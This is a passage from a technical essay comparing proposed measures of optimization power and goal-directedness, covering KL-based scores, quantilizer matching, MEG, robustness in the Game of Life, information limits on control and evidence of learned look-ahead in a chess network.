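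Several proposals in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* are choices of c. One divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives 0.39 for A and −0.20 for B. Another divides it by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.40 and −0.20. The commenter who suggested both thought the first suits weak optimizers and the second suits strong ones that come close to the maximum. The second is defined only if utility has an upper limit. The same commenter concluded that a measure based on utility shouldn't be in bits.

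*Optimisation Measures* treats the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure satisfying the six conditions can be interesting, but leaves open that a clever choice of c might still be useful. The theorem shows only that the measure must be proportional to the gain, so the "impossibility" in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds.

One reader rejected conditions 4 and 5. Suppose someone wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions give it the higher score, although the robbery is harder to pull off. A coauthor agreed that a measure of difficulty is a reasonable aim, but said that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and that a robber's skill is less impressive if the robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it. They disagree about what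 "optimization" should mean, and the theorem applies only to people who accept that optimization has to raise expected utility.

### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up condition 6. His idea starts from how much an action disturbs the world, whether or not the disturbance serves a goal. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. KL divergence can serve as the measure of disturbance:

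OP⁺ = the minimum of D(p‖r) over all distributions r with E(r) ≥ E(a)

In the example, the smallest change that matches action A's expected utility of 3 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence is (log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂(2/3)) ÷ 3 = 0.14 bits. Action A changed the probabilities much more by ruling out two of the three outcomes, but Garrabrant's measure counts only the 0.14 bits needed to reach the same expected utility.

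If an action lowers expected utility, OP⁺ is zero. *Optimisation Measures* therefore adds a negative part, the smallest disturbance that would repair the damage:

OP⁻ = the minimum of D(a‖r) over all distributions r with E(r) ≥ E(p)

The full score is OP⁺ − OP⁻, and at least one of the two terms is always zero. Action B gives the worst and best outcomes probabilities of 1/2 each. Changing these to 5/12 and 7/12 brings expected utility back to 7/3. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.02 bits, so Action B scores −0.02.

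The measure also gives sensible scores in Armstrong's example. When outcome 7 is worth ten trillion, the gamble between outcomes 4 and 7 scores about +0.46 bits. Guaranteeing outcome 6 scores about −0.19 bits, because doing nothing already gives a one-in-eight chance of ten trillion.

| Measure | Doing nothing | Action A | Action B | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
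| Utility-weighted fraction | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's ratio | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 | Translation, and continuity where the baseline is worth zero |
| Description length saved | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | Scaling |
| Share of the largest possible gain | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | None |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 | Convex-linearity |

Without condition 6, we can't find an action's score by averaging the scores of its outcomes. If the baseline is a fair coin and heads is the better outcome, a coin weighted 90% toward heads scores 0.74 bits and a fair coin scores 0. A 70% coin is halfway between them, but it scores 0.13 bits rather than their average, 0.37. The measure resembles entropy but has no counterpart to the information in a single message. This matters little to people who don't need the analogy with Shannon.

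The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence has a larger effect. Only certainty of the best outcome has the highest expected utility, and certainty makes D(p‖r) infinite because it rules out outcomes that the baseline allows. A system that guarantees the best of just three outcomes therefore scores infinitely many bits, while one that guarantees the worst scores −1.26. With the order reversed, D(r‖p), guaranteeing the best outcome scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, as in Yudkowsky's measure, and A scores 0.12 instead of 0.14. The reversed version seems easier to interpret for systems that nearly always succeed.

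The negative part measures how much it would take to undo the damage, which suits accidents. But a system that deliberately lowers someone's utility may have worked hard to do so. For that case, *Optimisation Measures* suggests using the smallest disturbance needed to produce an outcome that bad.

### Fitting a goal to behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it, then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is that policy's average improvement in log probability over guessing at random.

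In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then goes left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). If it always goes toward the cheese, the score is 0.69 nats (1 bit), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose choices can't affect the utility.

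The score doesn't depend on the unit of utility, because β is fitted to the behaviour. For one decision, the candidate policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β describes how sharply the system prefers better options. If we double the utilities, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would appear more goal-directed after the doubling, because the average log probability of its choices would rise from −0.13 to −0.018.

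For the three outcomes, a system that always picks the middle one scores 0.12 bits. The best-fitting policy picks the best outcome 48% of the time and the middle one only 36%, so the goal explains this system poorly. Reversing the KL divergence in Garrabrant's score also gives 0.12 bits, because when the baseline is uniform, the most random policy that reaches a given expected utility is also the one closest to the baseline.

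A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. They also extend the score to cases where the utility function is unknown, by searching a class of candidates for the one that predicts behaviour best. For instance, we might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction.

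*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an abstract optimizer with a power setting k instead of calculating a score. k starts at zero and has no upper limit. At k = 0, the optimizer leaves the initial distribution unchanged. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates on states with high value, and the expected value approaches the highest possible. This is enough to prove general statements about what happens as an AI system becomes more powerful, but k has no fixed unit. For example, one such optimizer multiplies each state's initial probability by 2^(k × the state's value) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If we double all the values, half the k has the same effect.

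### Is the ranking enough after all?

Altair later came to think that optimization has nothing to do with utility functions. In comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he defined it as a system's state moving up an ordering. Agents are a special kind of optimizer, and they need utilities because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Gradient descent, by contrast, just moves in whichever direction lowers a number, and natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out. Altair said he had never needed to put weights on the ordering to understand optimization.

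On this view, nothing is wrong with how Yudkowsky's measure treats action B. The action ends in either the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, or the best, which scores 1.58. The problem arises only when we average the two scores to judge the action in advance, and that is a question about choice under uncertainty. The question doesn't come up in the deterministic systems Altair works with, where each starting state leads to a single sequence of later states.

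*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, objects that most interesting environments are uncertain in practice, and that a ranking of outcomes often isn't enough to determine which of two agents does better in them. The ranking is enough if, for every level, one agent is at least as likely as the other to reach that level or higher. For example, an even chance of the middle and best outcomes is better than action A whatever the utilities are.

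The post finds problems even without uncertainty. If an agent improves the world, lets it get a little worse and then improves it again, we have to decide when to measure. We can't average ranks over time, because ranks only order states and don't measure how much better one is than another. We could use the best or worst state along the way, but using the best rewards an agent for reaching a peak once, and using the worst rewards it for avoiding any decline. Altair replied that only the final state matters, because once we know how good it is, earlier states add nothing.

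One possible fix is to convert the ranking into bits, with a reference agent as the baseline, and add up the expected bits over time. The post points out that this turns the ranking into a reward and the best optimizer into a reward maximizer, which casts doubt on whether the ordering alone is useful. Bits can also be poor stand-ins for utilities. In the three-outcome example, an agent that maximized expected bits would choose action B.

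Altair's position is reasonable for describing what a process has already done. It is much less useful for judging an AI system before anyone runs it, because that requires comparing uncertain outcomes, and a small chance of disaster can matter more than a likely gain.

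## Can a whole system be scored, and not only one outcome?

An AI system that answers thousands of requests produces thousands of outcomes, and people want to judge the system before most of them happen. One option is to average Yudkowsky's score over the outcomes the system might reach, but in the three-outcome example that average ranked action B above action A, although B lowers expected utility. Other researchers have tried to score the system directly by comparing it with a random process of known strength, examining how well it recovers from disturbance, or checking how well a goal predicts its behavior.

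### Matching a system to a quantilizer

A quantilizer is a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions a baseline distribution would produce, ranked by some utility function. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. A smaller q makes it more selective, and with q = 1 it follows the baseline. Researchers study quantilizers mainly because staying close to a baseline can limit harm, but Hubinger used them as a measuring scale in his 2020 post.

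He finds the quantilizer that earns at least as much expected reward as the system in a given environment, and gives the system a score of −log₂ q, where q is the top fraction the quantilizer picks from at random. A system that only matches a random pick from the top 10% scores 3.3 bits.

Hubinger defined q as the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer is at least as good as the system. But making q smaller never makes a quantilizer worse, so, taken literally, an even smaller fraction always qualifies. The definition works if we use the largest such fraction instead. That also removes a difficulty Hubinger mentioned, that q seems undefined if all actions in the top 0.1% are equally good. The largest fraction is then 0.1%, and a system that always picks one of those actions scores about 10 bits.

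In the eight-outcome problem with utilities from 0 to 7, a system that always reaches the best outcome scores 3 bits, as before. One that always reaches the second best gets a utility of 6, which is also the average utility of the top three outcomes, so q is 3/8 and the score is 1.4 bits instead of Yudkowsky's 2. A system that picks at random scores 0, while Yudkowsky's score for it averages 1.1 bits.

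The method also gets the three-outcome example right. A quantilizer with q = 7/9 matches action A's expected utility of 3, so A scores 0.36 bits. Doing nothing scores 0. Action B gets no score because it does worse than the baseline, which no quantilizer does. However, the method requires a full utility function, and changing how much better the best outcomes are can change the score.

The score still depends on the baseline. For a very general measure, Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler policies. Roughly, a policy's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A goal that only complicated policies can achieve then takes more bits of optimization.

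One reader objected that the universal prior can count an enormous policy as simple. If someone in a universe with very simple laws wrote down a policy that filled trillions of pages and left it in a prominent place, a short program could simulate that universe and copy out the policy. The policy would have a large weight, so a system that followed it would score few bits. It is hard to tell how often this would matter, because nobody can calculate a universal prior exactly.

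### Correcting for the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI agents, pointed out that Yudkowsky's formula with a universal prior is essentially the version of her own measure, goal-directed intelligence, that ignores limits on computing power. We fix a utility function, draw a program at random from the universal prior, and ask how likely that program is to do at least as well as the system. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

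Kosoy added that scores for different goals are not comparable until we correct for the complexity of the goal. Suppose a program consists of a general method that takes 1,000 bits to write down and a description of its goal. One copy has a goal that takes 10 bits to describe and another has a goal that takes 500. Any program that does better would usually have to contain the goal too, so such programs are much rarer for the second goal. The copies would score roughly 1,010 and 1,500 bits, although the method is the same. Subtracting the length of the goal gives about 1,000 for both:

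corrected score = −log₂ P(a random program does at least as well) − K(U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the utility function U.

The correction also cancels the score from goals invented after the fact, much as Yudkowsky's rule did for the thirty coin flips. A goal of producing exactly the flips that came up takes about as many bits to describe as it scores, so its corrected score is about zero.

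Hubinger accepted the correction. He had wanted to find out whether a training method serves some goals better than others, and without the correction, differences in the length of the goals would look like differences in strength. Another reader doubted that the correction suited this purpose, because a program with a fixed goal can't pursue a different one until somebody edits it, even if the edit is easy. The correction is right for scoring the general method, but it hides this limitation if we want to score the finished program.

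### Recovering from disturbance

A lottery winner scores 23 bits, even though a slightly different draw would have made them lose. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after disturbances. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and if someone pushes it partway up the slope, it rolls down again.

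Flint's first detailed example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that brings its square closer to 2. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the next steps correct the error and the program still gives the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after similar interference.

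The program Flint gives doesn't work for every starting estimate, although he writes that the estimate can be any number. A negative start leads to minus the square root of two, or to no answer if it is too far below zero. A start above about 22 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the estimates grow without limit. The example therefore also illustrates his general point that every basin has an edge.

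His definition does not require us to separate the optimizer from the thing it optimizes, or to imagine the world without the optimizer. A building crew and its materials form one system, which ends up with a finished house even if someone knocks down a wall overnight. A growing tree is also an optimizing system, although it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. A satellite is not one, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

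The definition also excludes the bottle cap, although Yudkowsky's measure would give it a score in bits. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If we put some of the water outside, it doesn't return.

Flint uses "robustness" for a system's ability to recover from disturbances, which depends on how many kinds it can absorb and how large they can be. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses. Changing one bit of its memory might stop it, and reversing one sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point. "Retargetability" is Flint's term for how easily a tiny change can give a system a new target while it remains an optimizing system.

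Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives these ideas exact definitions. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which fixed rules determine every cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours. An agent is a pattern of live cells, and its environment is whatever else is on the grid. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of environments if the grid reaches the target when the pattern is placed in any environment in the set. Disturbances, such as a moving group of cells that will later hit the pattern, are part of the starting environment.

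One example is the "eater", a pattern that destroys small moving patterns called gliders and returns to its original shape. If everything else on the grid is a glider heading toward the eater, the eater always ends up alone on the grid. Reaching a target from many environments is weak evidence of optimization by itself, because any pattern does so immediately if the target includes every state the grid might start in. Krakovna and Kumar therefore consider a system a stronger optimizer when it reaches a smaller target from a larger set of environments.

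They did not settle how to measure these sizes. Counting the states in a target treats every state as equally important, while measuring the length of the target's shortest description favours simple targets. They also had to withdraw the empty grid as an example of an optimizing system. They had listed it because a few isolated live cells soon die out and leave it empty again. But the same is true of the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

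Their work suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. They describe a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer, which anyone can retarget by changing its input. But if the environment changes that input, the pattern no longer reaches its original target. If the same holds for AI systems, a system that readily accepts new instructions would be less robust in pursuing any particular goal.

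### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, argued that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. Several measures turn this idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

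P(agent | behaviour) = G / (D + G)

where G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and D is the same for devices.

The formula was tested on paths that a triangle takes through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent tries to reach one of the balloons and takes the best step most of the time. Each device chooses its step based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. This gives 24 situations with four possible steps in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. The table lists minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, and the explanation with the lower value is preferred.

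| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The clumsy path to a balloon gives 11.5 nats of evidence for a goal and the perfect, direct path only 6.9, because the clumsy path was longer and its balloon was harder to reach. The formula therefore measures how sure we can be that a goal is present, not how well the system pursues it.

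The result also depends on which explanations we allow. The last path looks like a device if an agent can have only one goal, but like an agent if it can change goals. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device because the formula has no third option. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the probability as subjective.

MacDermott and colleagues leave out the devices and compare a goal with random choice. The mouse in their first example made one decision, but their formula covers a whole series:

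MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)) ], summed over all decisions

Here s is the situation the system faces, n is the number of options it has there, and d is the option it takes. E is the average over the system's own behaviour. As before, π_β is the most random policy for a given expected utility, and a higher β makes it more selective.

The calculation starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision to find π_β. The guess is raised if the system earns more expected utility than π_β and lowered if it earns less, until the two earn the same. That value of β gives the best prediction. This requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of its past behaviour is not enough.

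One test of the method used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach one corner without stepping off a cliff, while the wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 nats, or about 55 bits. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 nats. The score probably drops so steeply because π_β makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random slip is just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else.

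MacDermott and colleagues then made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three and four squares. The best policy's score fell to 21.4, then 16.8, and rose slightly to 18.9. With an easier goal, more policies do well by accident, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead trained a small neural network to find the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its path better.

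The score also depends on which part of the world we look at. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in scoring a language model on the text it produces. We have to score it on the effects of the text, and if we choose the wrong effects, we may miss a goal. One of their theorems makes finding the right effects a little easier. If a system can affect a distant result only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier result, so we can also detect its steering there.

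Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine one mouse in a maze with no cheese and another that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, and say that random movement in such cases looks the same as pursuing a goal. But MEG is zero in these cases, which seems right, since the mouse's path gives no evidence of what it wants.

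Their point about how detailed a goal should be is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. We can keep adding details to a goal, and we may not be able to tell from the behaviour we have seen where to stop. This happened in practice in CliffWorld, where a goal narrower than the true reward got the higher score.

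Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system and isn't an objective fact about the system. I wouldn't go that far when the environment and the list of goals are fixed, because any two observers who agree on those will calculate the same number.

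Some researchers look for tests that depend less on the choice of goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to separate willingness from ability. Everitt's team use controlled environments to estimate what a system can do, calculate how it would act on a task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with what it actually does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening in a system to find out whether it stores a goal and keeps it stable or only appears to have one. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) suggests measuring how far a system is from an ideal agent, but offers no experiments.

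### One process, several scores

Best-of-n is simple enough to score exactly. Suppose a program draws 1,024 options from a baseline without ties and keeps the best. An option's utility is the share of the baseline that ranks below it. The table gives scores in bits for this program, for one that keeps the worst draw, and for a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/1,024 of the baseline.

| Measure | Best of 1,024 | Worst of 1,024 | Quantilizer, q = 1/1,024 |
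|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged over runs | 10.8 | 0.001 | 11.4 |
| Matching quantilizer | 9.0 | none | 10.0 |
| KL divergence from the baseline | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

Yudkowsky's score for the best of 1,024 draws averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,024) ÷ ln 2 = 10.8 bits. This is more than the 10 bits for the winner's average position, because very lucky runs raise the average score more than unlucky runs lower it.

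The KL divergence is log₂ 1,024 − (1,023/1,024) × log₂ e = 10 − 1.44, or about 8.6 bits. It is lower than Yudkowsky's average because it measures only how much the selection changes each option's probability, while Yudkowsky's score also depends on where the winner lands within the favoured region. The quantilizer makes every option in its top fraction exactly 1,024 times as likely as before, so its KL divergence is 10 bits. Yudkowsky's average is still higher, by 1.44 bits.

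Hubinger described a quantilizer as basically equivalent to taking the best of 1/q draws, but here the two differ by a full bit. On average, q/2 of the baseline ranks above a quantilizer's pick, so a quantilizer needs a q of 2/1,025 to match the best of 1,024 draws, which therefore scores 9.0 bits. The gap also depends on how utility is distributed. If utility follows an exponential distribution, with a few options much better than the rest, the best of 1,024 scores 9.4 bits.

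The measures disagree most about the program that keeps the worst draw. KL divergence and MEG give it the same score as the program that keeps the best draw, because KL divergence ignores goals and MEG ignores whether the system pursues the goal or avoids it. Yudkowsky's measure gives it almost zero bits, and no quantilizer performs badly enough to match it. Anyone who reports that a system exerts "10 bits" therefore has to say which measure they used.

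If the baseline is a universal prior over programs, a system can't score more bits than the length of its own shortest program, because that program is itself one of those that do at least as well. A program that keeps the best of a trillion draws is only slightly longer than one that keeps the best of a thousand, so its maximum score is only slightly higher. By contrast, going from a thousand draws to a trillion raises Yudkowsky's score by about 30 bits.

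Flint's definition gives no number here, but it covers whether the program recovers from interference, which the scores leave out. Suppose the program stores the best option found so far, and someone replaces that option with a poor one after 512 draws. The remaining 512 draws will usually produce another good option, and the average score falls by only about 1 bit. If someone instead enters a poor option with a falsely high rating that no later draw can beat, the program returns that option however many draws remain.

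## Does it matter whether training or the trained system did the optimizing?

The program that draws 1,024 options and keeps the best averages 10.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Its programmer could instead make the draws in advance, save the best option and release a program that only prints it. The printing program does no searching, but its answers are just as good on average, so it gets the same average score. If a new problem ranks the options in an unrelated way, the drawing program searches again and still averages 10.8 bits, while the saved option does no better than a random pick, which averages 1.4 bits.

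Training an AI system can produce either a tuned rule that gives good answers in the situations it covers or a mesa-optimizer that compares possible actions each time it runs. In a familiar situation, the two may act identically and get the same score.

### Bottle caps, livers and missiles

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wrote about this problem before Hubinger and colleagues, who took the bottle cap example from him. He worried that programmers might train a network to control something and not notice that the network had started to search for actions by some standard of its own. He wanted a definition that would let someone check for this by inspecting the system without running it.

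Comparing the world with and without the system doesn't give us such a definition. Yudkowsky's rule about prediction excludes the bottle cap, but it doesn't clearly exclude Filan's other example, his liver, which has no simple description. Without his liver, Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. By this comparison, the liver is an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, although it only processes chemicals.

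One reader suggested attributing the optimization to whatever produced the object, since engineers made the bottle cap and evolution made the liver. Filan replied that this rule would also trace the Earth's crust back to an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without the crust. He later said he knew of no definition that did what he wanted.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process tries out explicit options, gets feedback on each and returns the best. Training works this way, since programmers use only the final network and don't care how bad the earlier ones were. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly a thousand routes and keep the best, so every adjustment matters and affects which adjustments are possible later.

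Bits are easier to count for selection because the options and the objective are explicit, so we can compare the chosen option with a random one. For a missile, we have to imagine routes it didn't take, choose a baseline and often guess the goal.

A system can control something without searching through options. A thermostat, for example, needs only a sensor and a switch. Demski compares a plant to a very complex thermostat, with no single part that stores its target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by fixed formulas. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer excludes all of these because none searches, but Demski suspects that systems start to resemble agents well before they search. He thinks it may be possible to invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and systems with complicated feedback loops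 high.

A chess program is a controller because it gets one attempt at each game, and a selector because it compares many possibilities before each move. We can therefore score the quality of its moves in real games, or score how well it finds the moves that its own evaluation rates highest. A program with a bad evaluation could do well on the second score and lose every game. Demski doesn't claim that the distinction between selection and control is sharp, and he considers whether they are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

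### Where training would put its bits

Hubinger and colleagues use bits to ask when training would produce a system that searches. Guaranteeing a given level of performance requires halving the set of possible policies a minimum number of times. Training can do this by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it by searching when it runs.

Their toy model has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and P grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Producing a network that can search with x bits costs f(x) of them. Training spends the rest on tuning and has to divide it among the N situations, but the network can apply all x bits of search to whichever situation it is in. The model assumes that training picks the x that gives each situation the most bits:

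x* = the value of x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x, where f(x) can't exceed P

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The total rises with x until x = N/2 or until the budget runs out at x = √1,000 ≈ 31.6, whichever comes first.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from tuning | Bits from search | Total | Total if training could only tune |
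|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999.75 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1 |

With ten kinds of situation, search adds little. With a thousand, tuning alone could give each situation only one bit, so training puts all its bits into search. In this example, training does this whenever there are 64 or more kinds of situation.

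Hubinger and colleagues compare this distinction with evolution. Plants mostly follow responses that evolution tuned directly, and these must be simple because they have to work across many conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the conditions they actually meet.

The gradual change in the table comes from the choice of f. If each bit of search takes a flat 50 bits, training uses no search below 50 kinds of situation and only search above that. If search takes 500 bits to set up, on top of x², training uses none at 44 kinds of situation and puts all its bits into search at 45. It is plausible that search takes many bits to set up, because half of a search algorithm may be useless. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it might never reach a good search algorithm if the networks along the way perform badly.

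The model also assumes that the difficulty of building a searcher doesn't depend on N. One reader objected that good search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is hard in general but easy if the links never form a loop. The reply was that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard it is to build an optimizer, but the reader doubted this. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is also too strong. If one rule serves many situations, the effective N is smaller and the same amount of tuning achieves more.

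The formula leaves out other pressures that affect whether training produces a searcher. A short program that can solve any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a training process that favours simple networks might produce a searcher even if it only uses that one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because a network can run faster if training has already worked out the answers. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were collections of tuned rules, since developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. They considered chess, Go and shogi exceptions, because the best programs used a search algorithm that programmers wrote by hand.

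### How much a system must observe

A system that adapts to its situation needs information about that situation. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much the information can help. They measure control by the fall in entropy, which is uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller acts on what it observes. Their theorem is

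ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the starting state of the thing it controls.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make either position more likely, so it removes no entropy. Seeing the switch gives the controller one bit of information, so it can make sure the switch always ends up off, which removes the full bit of entropy.

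Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* describes a closed-loop controller, after an observation, as an open-loop controller that starts from a smaller range of possible states. This explains the limit, because the observation removes I(X; C) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action that follows can remove at most ΔH_open more. The argument requires ΔH_open to be the most that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, not only from the actual one.

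The limit applies to the total, not to each bit. In one guessing game, a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. The player aims to make the output as predictable as possible.

| Digits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction from this digit |
|---|---|---|
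| 0 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The fifth digit carries one bit of information but removes 2.83 bits of entropy, because the first four were of little use without it. The total reduction of 5 bits is still no more than the 5 bits the player saw.

Entropy has the same weakness as KL divergence, because it doesn't depend on which outcome becomes more likely. Someone who has to go out every day dressed for the weather could make the result perfectly predictable by always staying at home, which takes no information. ΔH_open is therefore so large that the theorem can't show that they used any information about the weather. Measuring success at the actual goal gives a better answer. If rain is as likely as not, anyone who is suitably dressed 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather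 each day. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general costs than entropy.

The theorem also doesn't show whether a system searches. A table that lists the right action for every sensor reading can use as much information as a planner. A system that beats every blind controller by 10 bits must be getting at least 10 bits of information about its surroundings, but it might only be following a fixed rule, as a thermostat does.

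### What one bit can unlock

Wentworth asked how many more bits of optimization a system can perform if it observes one more bit, and guessed that the answer was at most one. He imagined giving the system a random goal and measured its optimization by how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. In the switch example, seeing the switch raises this measure from 0 bits to 1, which fits his guess.

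He later accepted a counterexample in which a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. A system that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while a system that knows the password controls all million bits. Observing the 50-bit password therefore makes far more than 50 bits of optimization possible.

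Observing a single bit can also make a large difference. Suppose a system submits a 20-digit binary number, and the machine accepts it only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. A system that can't see the hidden bit controls about 10 bits on average, because the machine rejects half of its numbers. One that can see it controls 19. A system can always guess a hidden bit and be right half the time, so it seems that observing one bit can't do much more than double its control. This argument is informal, and exact doubling can't be the rule, because in the switch example the system has no control without the observation and some control with it.

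These examples don't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how predictable a controller makes the final state, while Wentworth measures how many different outcomes a system could bring about, depending on its goal.

One participant objected that the world rarely works like a lock. Wentworth answered that a little knowledge often has large effects, and gave the example of the catalyst for making ammonia, which lets people produce large amounts of fertilizer and explosives. A trained system can carry general knowledge of this kind in its weights. It may then need to observe only a few details at run time to have large effects, so the amount it observes is a poor measure of their size.

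### Evidence of search inside trained networks

Outcomes don't show whether a network searches, so researchers have started to examine networks' internals. Chess is a convenient test because people know what looking ahead involves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, an explicit algorithm that explores possible continuations. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Training teaches it to predict which moves the tree search will spend the most time on, so some of that search's results end up in its weights.

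Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network without its tree search to see whether it looks ahead to its own future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. They found that it does look ahead, but only in certain positions.

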